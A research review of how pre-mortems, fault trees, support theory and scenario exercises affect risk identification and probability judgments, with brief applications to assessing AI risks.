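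The choice of case also favours the pre-mortem. The real project had run into serious trouble, so participants who were told that the plan had failed heard something close to the truth. If the project had gone smoothly, the announcement would have been false, and every serious failure cause on the list would have been a false alarm. The experiment included no such project, so its results don't show whether the technique helps people distinguish dangerous plans from sound ones.

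The number of hits can also rise just because a list gets longer. Suppose one team lists ten risks, one of which later occurs, and another lists twenty, two of which occur. The second team has found twice as many real risks, but the hit rate is one in ten for both lists. The longer list is better for a planner who can investigate all twenty risks, but its extra length doesn't help a forecaster decide how much weight to give a typical entry.

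A better test would use perhaps thirty past projects, some successful and some failed, that the participants could not recognise. Each team would name causes and estimate the chance of failure, and the researchers would compare both with the record. They would then know how often a newly named cause turns out to be real.

### Counts from a nuclear site

The Energy Facility Contractors Group, an association of companies that run sites for the US Department of Energy, reviewed 39 pre-mortems held over almost eight years at the Savannah River nuclear site. According to the group's *Use of Premortem Technique in Risk Identification* (2017), the sessions took about three hours each and identified 1,232 risks in total. Each session produced between 11 and 60 risks, with an average of 32.

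Projects at the site later reviewed their plans activity by activity, using brainstorming and often checklists, and added risks the pre-mortem had missed. Of the 425 risks in the projects' official registers, 313, or 74%, came from pre-mortems. That share is hard to interpret because the pre-mortems came first, so any risk that both methods would have found was counted under the pre-mortem. If the reviews had come first, they might have accounted for most of the total.

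The 112 risks that the pre-mortems missed may be more informative. Project staff had graded the risks by severity. About 19% of those from the pre-mortems were either in the high category or major events outside anyone's control, and EFCOG found similar proportions among those added later. That would mean about twenty of the missed risks were serious. A long list from a pre-mortem therefore doesn't show that the remaining dangers are minor, and a team has reason to keep some probability in its catch-all.

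With a small change of procedure, such counts could help to set the size of the catch-all. Ecologists estimate animal populations by comparing two independent samples, and a project could compare two independent lists in the same way:

estimated total causes = (causes on list A × causes on list B) / causes on both lists

If one team names 20 causes, another names 15, and 10 appear on both lists, the estimated total is 20 × 15 / 10 = 30. Together the teams have named 25, so about five are still missing. The method assumes that all causes are equally easy to find. In practice both teams will find the obvious ones, which inflates the overlap and makes the estimate too low. The method also estimates only how many causes are missing, so a team would still have to judge how probable they are. At Savannah River the second search wasn't independent, because the reviewers began with the pre-mortem's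 list.

EFCOG concluded that the pre-mortem elicits risks far more efficiently than other techniques, and recommended it as good practice. The evidence for efficiency was how quickly the lists grew. The review had no control group, and the reviewers did not report how many of the 1,232 risks came true. Miller and Rosenblum (2017) have used pre-mortems in the US government, but quietly, in a trusted group and without written records that could be examined later, partly because a leak could undermine support for the strategy under discussion.

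### Pre-mortems against other ways of asking for problems

Besides imagining failure, a pre-mortem team writes in silence, takes turns and is allowed to criticise, and any of these could lengthen the list of causes. EFCOG emphasises the silent writing, which can last 20 minutes and prevents the most vocal people from setting the direction. An experiment that compares a full pre-mortem with ordinary brainstorming can show that the pre-mortem works, but not that imagining failure is the reason.

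Madeline Peabody, a master's student at Michigan Technological University, came closer to separating them in a 2017 thesis. Two of her three experiments compared the pre-mortem with a worst-case prompt, which also directs attention to what could go badly wrong.

| Experiment | Participants | Compared with | Main results for the pre-mortem |
|---|---|---|---|
| Six field exercises | 52 Army cadets in teams | Standard military plan evaluation | Fewer fouls, less fixation, no change in time |
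| Engineering task | 72 individuals judging their group's plan | Worst-case prompt | No significant difference in number of reasons or solutions |
| Complex, unfamiliar plan | 82 people, alone or in groups | Worst-case prompt | More reasons |

The field experiment is unusual because Peabody measured what happened when the teams, who had planned under time pressure, carried out their plans. *Premortem light* (2016), an earlier report on 48 cadets, reports that each small team used a shortened pre-mortem for half of the exercises and its usual method for the other half. Comparing each team with itself removes the effect of differences in ability between teams. With the pre-mortem, the cadets made fewer errors and were less inclined to stay with an approach that wasn't working.

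This is stronger evidence of better plans than a long list would be, but it doesn't show whether imagining failure was necessary. The cadets' usual method may have involved less criticism of the plan, and a different prompt to look for problems might have helped as much.

Structured checks for possible failures also improved an AI system's plans. *SIMMER* (2026) tested OpenAI's GPT-5.4 on 100 planning tasks. When prompted to run through a set of these checks before writing each plan, the model produced an average of 1.48 fewer failures per task than with the ordinary prompt (95% confidence interval 1.02 to 1.97). Of that reduction, 0.90 came from failures that appear immediately and 0.58 from latent ones, which stay hidden at first. Irreversible failures fell by only 0.18, with an interval that just excluded zero.

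Peabody's comparisons with the worst-case prompt address imagined failure more directly, but their results differ. When 72 individuals judged their own group's plan, the pre-mortem did not significantly increase the number of reasons or solutions they gave. It did increase the number of reasons in an experiment where 82 people judged a complex plan that was new to them. Familiarity with the plan may explain the difference. People who had helped to make a plan might already know its weak points, while people new to it might benefit from having a definite failure to explain. But this is only a guess, because the experiments also differed in the task and in whether people worked in groups. The groups in the larger experiment also produced more solutions than individuals did.

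In both experiments the two prompts led people to name different kinds of reasons, even in the engineering task, where the totals were about equal. Comparing only the totals would have missed this difference. A team with time for both prompts might do better to use each once than to spend twice as long on either, because the second should lead to causes that the first tends to miss. But a different mix of causes is not always better. Gandhi (2021) found that pre-mortems can worsen bias in how people explain outcomes, by encouraging them to blame outside causes.

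These experiments give fairly good support to the pre-mortem as a replacement for ordinary brainstorming. They give much weaker support to the idea that people must imagine the failure as certain, which has one favourable result and one null result against the closest alternative. To settle this, researchers could give everyone the same time, the same silent writing and the same permission to criticise, and vary only whether the instructions say that the plan "has failed" or "might fail". They would also need to judge the quality of the causes, since the 1989 experiment already gives reason to expect a longer list from the "has failed" wording.

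### Tools for listing the harms of AI

AI developers need some help imagining how their work could cause harm. In 2020 NeurIPS, a leading AI research conference, began asking authors to describe the possible harmful effects of their work. Boyarskaya, Olteanu and Crawford read 35 of these papers for *Overcoming Failures of Imagination in AI Infused System Development and Deployment* (2020). Some authors considered only harms involving war, government or mass disaster, and some wrote that theoretical work posed no foreseeable risk. Boyarskaya and her colleagues doubted that checklists would solve the problem, because a general list can limit what people imagine.

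Wang, Kulkarni and colleagues (2024), in *Farsight*, tested a more specific aid, a program of the same name that reads the prompt a developer is writing for an AI application. It displays news reports of related AI incidents, along with possible uses, affected people and harms that a language model generates for that application. In the researchers' preliminary interviews, none of the six developers without expertise in responsible AI said they usually thought about harms while writing prompts.

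The main study had 42 participants, recruited at Google, who went through three stages:

1. They spent up to ten minutes alone listing the harms that an AI email summariser might cause.
2. They spent up to 25 minutes on a system for detecting toxic text, with the help of one of three tools.
3. They again worked alone for up to ten minutes, this time on an article summariser.

In the second stage, 14 people used Farsight, 14 used a simpler version called Farsight Lite, and 14 used a written guide that combined Microsoft's questions about harm with a list of 20 harm categories. The researchers could compare the first and third stages to see whether people had learned something that lasted after the tool was gone.

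Participants who had used Farsight named an average of 2.42 more harms in the third stage than in the first, and those who had used Farsight Lite named 3.00 more. Those who had used the written guide named 0.14 fewer. Practice alone therefore doesn't seem to explain the gains, since the guide group had just as much of it. The researchers tested each group's change against zero, which is less direct than comparing the groups with each other, but the gap between the Farsight groups and the guide group is large.

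Seven people with experience in responsible AI, including four who co-wrote the paper, rated the harms from all stages without knowing which tool had led to each one. Three raters judged how likely and how severe each harm was. Neither average likelihood nor average severity changed significantly between the first and third stages.

A list of harms can become more useful even if their average seriousness doesn't change. If someone names five harms before using the tool and eight afterwards, and two in five are serious each time, the number of serious harms rises from two to about three. But the unchanged average does give a team reason not to treat the new harms as more alarming than the old ones.

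The ratings were too noisy for a firm conclusion either way. Wang and colleagues measured agreement between raters with Cohen's kappa, on which 0 is the agreement expected by chance and 1 is perfect agreement. The values were 0.14 for likelihood and 0.09 for severity. When informed people agree so little, a real change in the average could easily go unnoticed. The researchers also did not check the raters' opinions about likelihood against how often such harms occur.

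Farsight's users learned to name more harms without being asked to imagine that their application had already failed, so prospective hindsight isn't necessary for such learning. But the written guide also asked for harms, and its users showed no lasting gain, so asking people for problems isn't always enough. The most likely explanation is that concrete examples taught people what to look for, especially the different groups of people an application might affect. But participants also found Farsight easier to use than the guide, and the study can't separate the effect of its examples from that of its design.

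More recent work also suggests that specific cues help people recall failures. For *Babysitting AI Agents* (2026), researchers drew up 23 categories of AI agent failure from Reddit posts and asked 73 users to recall a failure of their own. Only 36 described a specific one, and the answers covered 14 of the categories. When the same users then read concrete scenarios, each of the 23 categories had at least some users who said they had experienced it. Users therefore remembered failures they hadn't mentioned, and a cue was enough to bring them to mind.

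The comparison somewhat exaggerates the difference, because each person was asked to recall one experience but later responded to many scenarios, and people may say yes to a scenario that only resembles something they experienced. Even so, a company planning a pre-mortem for an AI agent could reasonably show its staff real incidents after they have written their own lists. Showing the incidents earlier might lead everyone to write down the same ones.

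A team might also ask a language model for the causes directly. In *Can LLMs Anticipate Their Cruxes?*, Reber, Reber and colleagues (2026) tested whether models can name in advance the questions their forecasts will depend on. They had models forecast each of 59 college basketball games and 15 events from the forecasting site Metaculus many times. They then compared the forecasts in pairs to find the factual questions on which the forecasts differed and whose answers could have changed the conclusion. They also asked a model to predict those questions beforehand, using 11 prompts for the Metaculus events, including a pre-mortem.

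The researchers grouped questions that meant the same thing and measured how often a group contained both a predicted question and an actual one. They shuffled the "predicted" and "actual" labels and measured again. The overlap was smaller with the true labels than with the shuffled ones, so the two lists consisted largely of different questions. Before one game, for instance, a model predicted that free throws might be decisive, but one of the points on which its forecasts actually differed was whether a team had forced 23 turnovers in a game ten days earlier.

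For the Metaculus events, the model that made the predictions saw only the question, while the forecasting model could search the web, so some of the mismatch may come from missing information. That explanation doesn't apply to the basketball games, where the predictions and forecasts were based on the same scouting reports. The researchers did not test whether the predicted questions mattered to the games. They also pooled the answers to all the prompts, so the result is only weak evidence about the pre-mortem in particular. Still, a company that asks a model what could change its risk estimate may receive a sensible list of questions that have little to do with how the model arrives at that estimate.

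## Experiments on confidence and judged probability

Naming more causes of failure may change how likely people think failure is. Some researchers measured this by asking people how confident they were in a plan before and after a pre-mortem. Others asked for probabilities and varied how many causes the question listed. Only a few of these studies checked whether the answers were accurate.

### Confidence after a pre-mortem

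*Evaluating the effectiveness of the PreMortem technique on plan confidence* (Veinott, Klein and Wiggins, 2010) describes an experiment in which 178 university students assessed a lockdown plan for an outbreak of H1N1 influenza. The five conditions included a pre-mortem, a list of pros and cons, and a list of cons alone. According to *The premortem*, confidence in the plan fell about twice as far after the pre-mortem as after either kind of list. The students then wrote down solutions, and those who had done the pre-mortem regained the most confidence.

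Listing cons also directs attention to a plan's faults, so attention to faults alone can't explain why confidence fell further after a pre-mortem. Veinott and her colleagues attributed the larger fall partly to the assumption that the plan had certainly failed. But students who are told that a plan has failed may also take this as a hint that the experimenters think badly of it.

The recovery in confidence is also hard to interpret. The students' solutions may have improved the plan, which would justify the recovery. But writing down a solution may be reassuring whether or not it would work, and the students whose confidence had fallen furthest had the most to regain. Either way, an organisation that asks for a risk estimate straight after people list failures will probably get a more pessimistic one than if it waits until they have proposed solutions.

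In *Premortem*, Keysor, Wojtyna and Veinott tested whether imagining success has the opposite effect to imagining failure. They gave 53 students an email from their university's IT department about a possible security breach, which told them to change their passwords within five days or lose access to the network. The students rated their confidence in this plan from 0 to 100. One group then did a pre-mortem, imagining that the plan had completely failed and explaining why. A second group did the same for complete success, and the rest did an unrelated task. When the students rated the plan again, confidence had fallen more in the pre-mortem group than in the other two. Those who imagined success did not differ significantly from those who did the unrelated task, although groups of about 18 people are too small to rule out a modest effect.

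In a second experiment with 43 students, a pre-mortem changed confidence about as much when they worked alone as when they worked in groups. This suggests that hearing colleagues' doubts, which Klein considered a main benefit of the method, is not needed for confidence to fall.

*Problems with Premortems*, by Gandhi, Duke and Schweitzer, reports the largest set of experiments, with 2,345 participants. People predicted basketball playoffs or fantasy football results, set themselves a health goal, or estimated how many anagrams they would solve. Some then imagined a bad outcome and listed at least two reasons for it. Others did the same for a good outcome or for an outcome the instructions left open, and in some of the studies one group skipped this step. The pre-mortem lowered confidence, especially compared with imagining a good outcome.

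The pre-mortem also led people to blame more of their imagined failures on things outside their control, such as the weather or bad luck. Bad luck can ruin any plan, so thinking of it gives people little reason to be less confident in a particular plan and doesn't show them how to fix it. Participants who had done a pre-mortem were no more likely than the others to use an opportunity to improve their results, for example by doing research or changing their prediction.

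### Better calibration or more pessimism

In the influenza and password experiments, the researchers had no outcome to compare with the students' ratings, so they could not tell whether students had become better calibrated or only more pessimistic. If a student's confidence fell from 80 to 60, the new rating may have been more or less accurate than the old one.

Gandhi and her colleagues describe the fall in confidence as a reduction in overconfidence, but the results on their poster are confidence ratings, which they do not compare with performance. Their tasks would have allowed that comparison, since the basketball teams played their games and the participants could attempt the anagrams.

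The Behavioural Insights Team's *Stay calibrated* (2025) argues that any method meant to correct biased thinking should be judged by calibration. These three sets of experiments show fairly consistently that a pre-mortem lowers confidence, but they do not show whether it improves calibration.

### Causes missing from the list

People might lower their confidence after a pre-mortem because they had left too little room for causes they hadn't thought of. The best-known evidence for this kind of neglect is an experiment about cars that won't start, reported in *Fault trees* (Fischhoff, Slovic and Lichtenstein, 1978). A fault tree is a diagram that sorts the ways a system can fail into branches. *Facts vs. Fears* (Slovic, Fischhoff and Lichtenstein, 1980) says the researchers showed 93 students a tree with six named branches and a seventh for "all other problems". Two smaller groups saw trees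 with three of the named branches missing. Everyone estimated how many of every 100 starting failures belonged to each branch.

| Branch | Full tree | Starting, ignition and mischief missing | Battery, fuel and engine missing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Battery | 26.4% | 43.2% | |
| Starting system | 19.5% | | 35.7% |
| Fuel system | 19.3% | 30.9% | |
| Ignition system | 14.4% | | 34.3% |
| Engine | 7.6% | 11.6% | |
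| Mischief | 5.1% | | 7.3% |
| All other problems | 7.8% | 14.0% | 22.7% |
| "All other" if consistent with the full tree | 7.8% | 46.8% | 61.1% |

When the starting, ignition and mischief branches were missing, the students should have added those branches' 39 percentage points to "all other problems". They added only about six and assigned the rest to the branches they could still see.

The researchers repeated the experiment with professional mechanics averaging about 15 years of experience. Those who saw the full tree gave "all other problems" 6.0%. Those who saw the tree without starting, ignition and mischief gave it 21.5%, but 44.1% would have been consistent with the first group's answers. Slovic and colleagues considered the mechanics almost as insensitive to the missing branches as the students. The mechanics did a little better than that suggests, moving about 41% of the missing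 share to "all other", compared with 16% for the students who saw the same tree. But there were only 13 mechanics in one group and 16 in the other.

These percentages divide up failures that have already happened, so by themselves they don't measure how likely people thought a failure was. In a second study, people who saw a tree with missing branches judged cars less likely to fail to start, for any reason, than people who saw the full tree did. A team working from a short list of dangers may therefore underestimate the total risk, and a pre-mortem that adds the missing dangers should raise the team's estimate.

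The "consistent" figures come from the students who saw the full tree, not from repair records. The experiment therefore shows that people contradict each other when they see different lists, but not which group was closer to the truth. The students who saw the full tree may also have neglected causes that the researchers left out of it.

People in the 1978 research also judged a branch more important when the researchers split it in two, although the two branches covered the same problems. An AI company that replaces "misuse" on its list with "misuse by criminals" and "misuse by everyone else" could therefore give misuse more weight without having discovered anything. Adding detail to the whole tree, or to some of its branches, had only small effects.

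Russo and Kolzow (1994), in *Where Is the Fault in Fault-Trees*, tested three explanations for why people's estimates for "all other problems" stay too low. The first was availability, meaning that people judge causes by how easily they come to mind, and causes missing from the tree don't. The second was ambiguity. A corroded cable could count as a battery problem or a starting problem, so someone who sees only the battery branch may reasonably put it there. The third was credibility, meaning that people trust whoever drew the tree to have included everything important.

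Russo and Kolzow varied how credible a fault tree's source seemed, and separately observed which causes people could think of and how they sorted them. Availability, or how easily causes came to mind, was a broad threat to estimates, and ambiguity added to the error when the tree's designers could not remove it. Credibility explained none of the error. A team therefore has to help people think of what its list is missing, which is the purpose of a pre-mortem, and can't expect to solve the problem just by warning them that the list may be incomplete.

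### Support theory

The psychologists Amos Tversky and Derek Koehler offered a general explanation in *Support Theory* (1994). In their view, people attach probabilities to descriptions of events, and two descriptions of the same event can receive different probabilities. Each description has some support, meaning the strength of the evidence for it that comes to mind. The judged probability of A rather than B is A's share of the total support:

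P(A rather than B) = s(A) / (s(A) + s(B))

Spelling out the cases that make up A can raise s(A) by reminding people of cases they had overlooked or making familiar ones more prominent. This increase produces the unpacking effect.

Suppose "the project fails" has support 2 and "the project succeeds" has support 8. The judged probability of failure is 2/10, or 20%. In a pre-mortem, the team splits failure into three named causes, each with support 1. Failure now has support 3, so its judged probability rises to 3/11, or 27%. The team has learned nothing new about the project, unless it had previously overlooked one of the causes.

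In one experiment, researchers described a criminal trial and asked some people how likely it was that the trial would not end in a guilty verdict. They asked others how likely it was to end in "either a not guilty verdict or a hung jury". The two questions mean the same thing, but the median answer to the second was higher, perhaps because the wording reminded people of hung juries.

Unpacking the alternative has the opposite effect. If the team also lists ways the project could succeed, and this raises the support for success from 8 to 12, the judged probability of failure returns to 3/15, or 20%. An ordinary pre-mortem unpacks only failure, so support theory predicts that it will raise estimates of failure for both sound and dangerous plans.

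The theory fits less well with the students who imagined that the password plan had succeeded, since their confidence did not rise detectably. One possible reason is that a plan already describes how to succeed but mostly leaves out how it could fail, so its readers have little left to unpack when they imagine success.

Tversky and Koehler also found that people's estimates for the separate cases tend to add up to more than their estimate for the whole, and that the excess is smaller when people estimate frequencies rather than probabilities. A team could therefore ask "Of 100 projects like this one, how many would fail?" instead of asking for the chance that this one will. It should also be wary of adding up separate estimates for a long list of items.

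### When naming causes lowers the estimate

Unpacking sometimes reduces an estimate, which support theory in its original form doesn't allow. Hadjichristidis, Sloman and Wisniewski (2001), in *Judging the Probability of Representative and Unrepresentative Unpackings*, gave 162 British and American students short descriptions of people and events. One described Sarah, a cheerful eight-year-old who loves her stuffed animals. Some students judged how likely she was to hate some types of pets, while others were asked about "tarantulas or some other types of pets" or "horses or some other types of pets". Tarantulas, unlike horses, are a typical example of a pet that a child might hate.

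| Wording of the question | Mean judged probability |
|---|---|
| No example | 56.2 |
| Typical example | 57.3 |
| Untypical example | 44.6 |

On average over several items, mentioning a typical example hardly changed the answers, while mentioning an untypical one lowered them by almost 12 points. Sloman, Rottenstreich and colleagues found the same pattern in *Typical versus atypical unpacking and superadditive probability judgment* (2004). For instance, people thought death from "pneumonia, diabetes, cirrhosis, or any other disease" less likely than death from "a disease".

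The researchers' explanation is that people think of a few typical examples when they judge a broad category. An example in the question can replace these instead of adding to them. If a team is thinking of a common cause of failure with support 2, and an exotic cause with support 1 replaces it, the judged probability of failure falls from 20% (2/10) to about 11% (1/9). An untypical example with more support than the usual ones would raise the estimate.

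The variety of the examples in a question can also affect people's answers. For *Diversity Effects in Subjective Probability Judgment*, Hadjichristidis, Geipel and Gopalakrishna Pillai ran four experiments with 1,115 people in total. In one item, they asked how likely an Italian businessman was to travel to "Warsaw, Budapest, Prague or some other European city" in the coming month. Another version named Warsaw, Marseilles and Helsinki. Overall, people gave higher probabilities when the examples were more varied, possibly because these brought more of the category to mind. People might likewise give a higher answer to a risk question that mentions a data leak, a factory accident and a fraud than to one that mentions three kinds of data leak.

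These results may not apply to a pre-mortem, where people think of the causes themselves. In the 2001 experiment, some students studied a list of words that included the untypical examples and then answered the plain question. Their estimates averaged 55.0, close to the 56.2 average of students who saw no list. Having an unlikely cause in mind therefore didn't lower the estimate unless the cause was part of the question. Listing outlandish failures may do no harm to a team's estimate as long as the team leaves them out of the question it finally answers.

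### How hard it is to think of reasons

A longer list can also reduce the estimate if people find it hard to produce. In *Integrating Temporal Biases*, Sanna and Schwarz asked different groups of psychology students about a real exam 28 days beforehand, a few minutes beforehand or after they had learned their grades. Most of the students first listed three or 12 things that might lead them to do well, or three or 12 that might lead them to do badly. They found it easy to list three and difficult to list 12, and those asked for 12 listed about ten on average.

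Before the exam, the students rated their chances on 11-point scales, on which higher numbers mean more confidence in success:

| When they answered | No list | Three reasons | Twelve reasons |
|---|---|---|---|
| 28 days before | 8.2 | 6.9 (for doing badly) | 7.0 (for doing well) |
| Minutes before | 7.0 | 8.2 (for doing well) | 8.0 (for doing badly) |

Students who struggled to list 12 reasons they might do badly were more confident afterwards than students who had listed none, perhaps because the difficulty made failure seem unlikely. In a simple version of support theory, every cause adds some support, so ten reasons for failure should have had more effect than three.

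Sanna and Schwarz also compared predictions with behaviour. Four weeks before the exam, students predicted when they would finish studying and how much time they would spend on it, and the researchers averaged the two answers into one figure in days. Students who made no list predicted 4.4 days, while students asked just before the exam what they had done reported 0.3. Students who had listed three reasons for doing badly came much closer, predicting 1.1 days. Those who had listed 12 predicted 4.5, so the longer list did not correct their optimism. The predictions and reports came from different students, but unlike most of the pre-mortem experiments, this one includes something close to an outcome.

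This would matter for how a team runs a pre-mortem. Asking each person for 20 reasons could leave everyone reassured, while asking ten people for two reasons each would produce a list of the same length without making the task hard for anyone. Gandhi and her colleagues asked for only two or more reasons, and confidence fell, as this account predicts.

But the evidence from the exam experiment is weak. Each combination of timing and list had only about 15 of the 227 students. Sanna resigned from the University of Michigan in 2012 after the psychologist Uri Simonsohn questioned data in some of Sanna's later work, and journals retracted several of Sanna's papers. Other researchers should repeat the experiment before anyone relies on it.

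### Thinking about what one does not know

In a pre-mortem, people imagine that a plan has failed and explain why, so every answer counts against the plan. In *Known Unknowns*, Walters, Fernbach and colleagues (2015) instead asked people to identify information they were missing, which could support or undermine their judgment. They also checked the effect against correct answers, which makes their experiments some of the most useful evidence on calibration.

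In one experiment, 254 students answered eight general knowledge questions with four options each and stated their confidence in each answer. Before stating their confidence, some wrote down two unknown facts that would have helped them choose. If the question was which of four cars had the largest engine, one such fact might be whether a particular car was a saloon or an SUV. Others wrote two reasons for options they had rejected, an older technique known as considering the alternative.

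| | Confidence | Answers correct | Overconfidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| No exercise | 61.1% | 37.6% | 23.5 points |
| Listing unknowns | 56.8% | 41.3% | 15.5 points |
| Considering the alternative | 61.4% | 44.2% | 17.2 points |

Listing unknowns reduced overconfidence by a third, partly by making people less sure. Considering the alternative left confidence unchanged but helped people choose the right answer, apparently because some of them noticed that an option they had rejected was better. This improved their calibration, which researchers would have missed if they had measured only confidence.

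Walters and colleagues designed the next experiment to distinguish better calibration from pessimism. They gave 250 people 20 two-option questions drawn at random from nine subjects. Participants answered the first ten without an exercise and the last ten with one. Listing unknowns lowered average confidence from 67.8% to 62.8%, while the share of correct answers stayed at about 62%, so overconfidence fell from 5.5 percentage points to 0.8.

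The researchers then separated topics on which people were normally overconfident, such as the calories in food, from those on which they were well calibrated or underconfident, such as the populations of US states. Listing unknowns cut overconfidence in the first group from 15.3 points to 6.8. In the second, people were already slightly underconfident, and the change from −2.6 to −3.9 was not significant. If listing unknowns had simply made people more pessimistic, it would have lowered confidence by a similar amount in both groups.

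The evidence for a selective effect is promising but not conclusive. The difference between the two kinds of subject narrowly missed statistical significance (p = 0.063), and the confidence interval for the well-calibrated subjects included a fall of about six points. Considering the alternative had no clear effect in either kind.

Walters and his colleagues acknowledge that the exercise can only bring up unknowns a person would recognise as relevant. Someone who doesn't know that a nuclear weapon needs enriched uranium won't list "whether Iraq has enriched uranium" as an unknown. Experts should therefore gain more from the exercise than novices, and nobody can use it to find a danger that depends on a concept they lack.

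It is also difficult to apply to rare events. According to the researchers, people who notice how much they don't know move towards giving every option the same probability, which is 50% for a two-option question. That is sensible for a trivia question one knows nothing about, but not for a question such as whether an AI system will cause a serious accident this year. A team that starts at 3% and moves towards 50% will raise its estimate whatever the unknown facts are.

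### When a higher estimate is a better one

The Brier score gives an exact condition for when a rise in the estimate is an improvement. Suppose a team gives the same probability of failure, f, to many similar plans, and a fraction q of them fail. Its average score is then

(f − q)² + q(1 − q)

The second term doesn't depend on the team's estimate, so only the distance between f and q matters. Raising the estimate from a to b improves the score if q is greater than their midpoint, (a + b)/2. In the support theory example, a rise from 20% to 27% improves the score if more than about 23.6% of such projects fail, and worsens it if fewer do.

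Whether the true rate is above the midpoint depends largely on how the team reached its first estimate. Suppose the causes it named have a combined probability of 10% and the unnamed ones add another 10%, so the true rate is 20%. If the team allows for missing causes about as poorly as the students with the incomplete fault trees did, it will add perhaps 2 points and estimate 12%. A pre-mortem that raises the estimate to 18% corrects most of the neglect, but one that raises it to 32% leaves it further from the true rate than it was at 12%.

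Raising an estimate after imagining disasters is most likely to help when people based the estimate on a short list of causes and gave little probability to anything not on the list. The engineers of the Teton Dam in Idaho seem to have done this. A congressional committee blamed the dam's collapse in 1976 on their certainty that they had solved the many problems that arose during construction. Slovic and his colleagues point out that about one new dam in 300 failed when its reservoir first filled, and that engineers typically did not calculate a probability of failure. An engineer who had started from that record would have had less reason to raise her estimate after imagining disasters, because the record already included failures from causes that nobody had listed.

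Thinking of new causes can also raise estimates too far when those causes are rare and dramatic. In a study that Slovic and his colleagues describe, people were told how many Americans died in motor accidents each year and then estimated the deaths from 40 other causes. They overestimated deaths from botulism (183, when the true figure was 2) and tornadoes (564, against 99), but underestimated deaths from strokes (about 7,000, against about 209,000). People could therefore overestimate the probability of failure when working from a list full of spectacular causes, and underestimate it when the list leaves out dull, common ones.

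Slovic and his colleagues warned that discussing an unlikely hazard may make it seem more probable, whatever the evidence. Their example was recombinant DNA research in the 1970s. Scientists raised the remote possibility that newly created organisms might escape, and people soon talked as if the laboratories were already full of them. Philip Tetlock, a psychologist who studies forecasting, found a similar problem when he had experts work through detailed scenarios.

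For a new kind of AI system there may be no good record to start from, so a team could either neglect the catch-all or overshoot. It can reduce the risk of overshooting by merging entries that describe the same failure, and by listing routes to success as carefully as routes to failure before giving a number. It can also ask what information is missing. This exercise has the best evidence of improving calibration, although that evidence comes from trivia questions.

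## Scenario exercises and forecasts checked against outcomes

Researchers may have to wait years to score a forecast about an election or a new technology, so most of those who have tested scenario exercises have instead measured whether participants become more or less confident. A few have checked forecasts against outcomes, mainly in research that Philip Tetlock led or joined. Scenarios made experts' forecasts worse in one of his exercises, but a short lesson on using scenarios improved forecasts in a later tournament.

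### Scenarios and the width of a range

When a forecast is a number, people can show how confident they are by giving a range. A manager might expect a market share of 20% in five years and be 90% sure that it will fall between 18% and 22%. If she gives a wider 90% range after a scenario exercise, she has become less confident.

Two early experiments with such ranges had opposite results. In *Multiple scenario development*, Schoemaker (1993) had business students forecast strategic issues of their own choice, such as a company's profit margin. Their ranges widened after they used scenarios. Kuhn and Sniezek (1996) had psychology undergraduates make forecasts spanning five decades, on subjects such as world population and the murder rate in Chicago. Students who used scenarios became more confident than a control group.

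Phadnis, Caplice and colleagues (2014) write in *Effect of Scenario Planning on Field Experts' Judgment of Long-Range Investment Decisions* that the difference may come from the design of the experiments. Schoemaker had no control group, and his students knew more about their subjects. The number of scenarios doesn't seem to be the reason, because Kuhn and Sniezek's students gained confidence whether they used one scenario or several.

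Schoemaker thought that scenarios help by using one bias to offset another. People often commit the conjunction fallacy: they judge a detailed story more probable than the event alone, although each added detail can only make the story less probable. A manager who is too sure that the future will resemble the present may give too much weight to a vivid story about a different future, and so end up with a more sensible range of estimates. But the two errors cancel out only if they are about the same size.

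A wider range can be better or worse. One common score for a 90% range is its width plus 20 times the distance by which the outcome falls outside it. Lower scores are better. Suppose the manager widens her range to 14–26%.

| Range | Score if the share is 20% | Score if the share is 24% |
|---|---|---|
| 18% to 22% | 4 | 44 |
| 14% to 26% | 12 | 12 |

The exercise has made her forecast needlessly vague if the share turns out to be 20%, but it has saved her from a large error if the share turns out to be 24%. Schoemaker, Kuhn and Sniezek all treated the width of a range as a sign of how uncertain the students felt, so their results don't show whether the students should have felt more uncertain.

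*Adapting Scenario Planning to Create an Expectation for Surprises*, by Derbyshire, Dhami and colleagues, found that the wording of the instructions also affects the width of the range between people's high and low estimates. Planners in a standard workshop look for outcomes that are extreme but still plausible. In the study, 264 people received diagrams of the causes that might raise or lower monthly COVID-19 deaths in England, about six months ahead, and the median British house price, a year ahead. Some had to give a "probable" high and low value, others a "plausible" pair, and the rest a "surprising" pair.

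People asked for "surprising" values gave the widest ranges for both house prices and deaths. The gap between "surprising" and "plausible" was about two-thirds of a standard deviation for house prices and less than a third for deaths. "Plausible" ranges were slightly wider than "probable" ones for house prices, but there was no clear difference for deaths. Adding more causes to the diagrams had no effect.

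Telling workshop participants to keep their scenarios plausible may therefore keep them close to what they already expect. But nobody can check the calibration of a "surprising" value, because it comes with no stated probability, and an absurd number satisfies the instruction as well as a realistic extreme. The study participants were also members of the public recruited online, while real workshops normally bring in people who know the subject.

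Derbyshire and colleagues doubt that a catch-all "other" category is enough to prepare people for surprises, and want risk assessors to list as many of the possibilities in it as they can separately. That is good advice for finding dangers, but assessors must still decide how much probability to move from "other" to the newly listed possibilities.

### Experts who judged real investments

Phadnis and colleagues worked with experts instead of students. They ran one-day workshops for three American transport organisations that wanted advice on investments such as highways, railways and ports for the next 30 years. The participants included company executives and government planners, and they knew the organisations would use their answers.

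At two of the workshops, one for a state transport department and one for an ocean port, the procedure was as follows:

1. A few days beforehand, each expert said whether the organisation should make each investment, and how confident they were in that advice.
2. The researchers assigned each expert at random to one scenario. The experts read about it, watched a video and discussed it in a group.
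3. Each group voted on which investments would be useful or wasteful in its scenario, and its members answered the original questions again.
4. Everyone saw all the scenarios and the other groups' votes, then answered the questions a final time.

At the port, experts changed 69.5% of their 285 judgements between the first and last questionnaires, but their average confidence hardly moved, from 0.811 to 0.814. At the state department, experts changed 55% of 343 judgements, again with no clear change in the overall pattern of confidence. They also became more sceptical of the investments, advising against 20% of them before the workshop and 27% after it. Average confidence alone would not have shown how much the experts' judgements changed.

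The experts' views tended to move towards whatever their scenario favoured. When experts at the port changed their minds after seeing one scenario, 63% of the changes favoured the investment if their group had found it useful in that scenario, compared with 31% if their group had found it wasteful.

The random draw gave the experts no information about which future was coming. If drawing a future with heavy rail traffic makes one expert favour a railway more, and drawing a future without any turns another against it, at most one of them has moved towards the right answer. A workshop that splits people among scenarios should therefore ask for estimates only after everyone has seen all of them. The same applies to a tabletop exercise on AI in which players experience a single future.

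The size of this effect is uncertain, because the experts' votes determined which investments counted as useful. An expert who came to like a railway for an unrelated reason would probably also have voted for it. There was also no control group, so nobody can tell how many judgements would have changed after a day of ordinary discussion.

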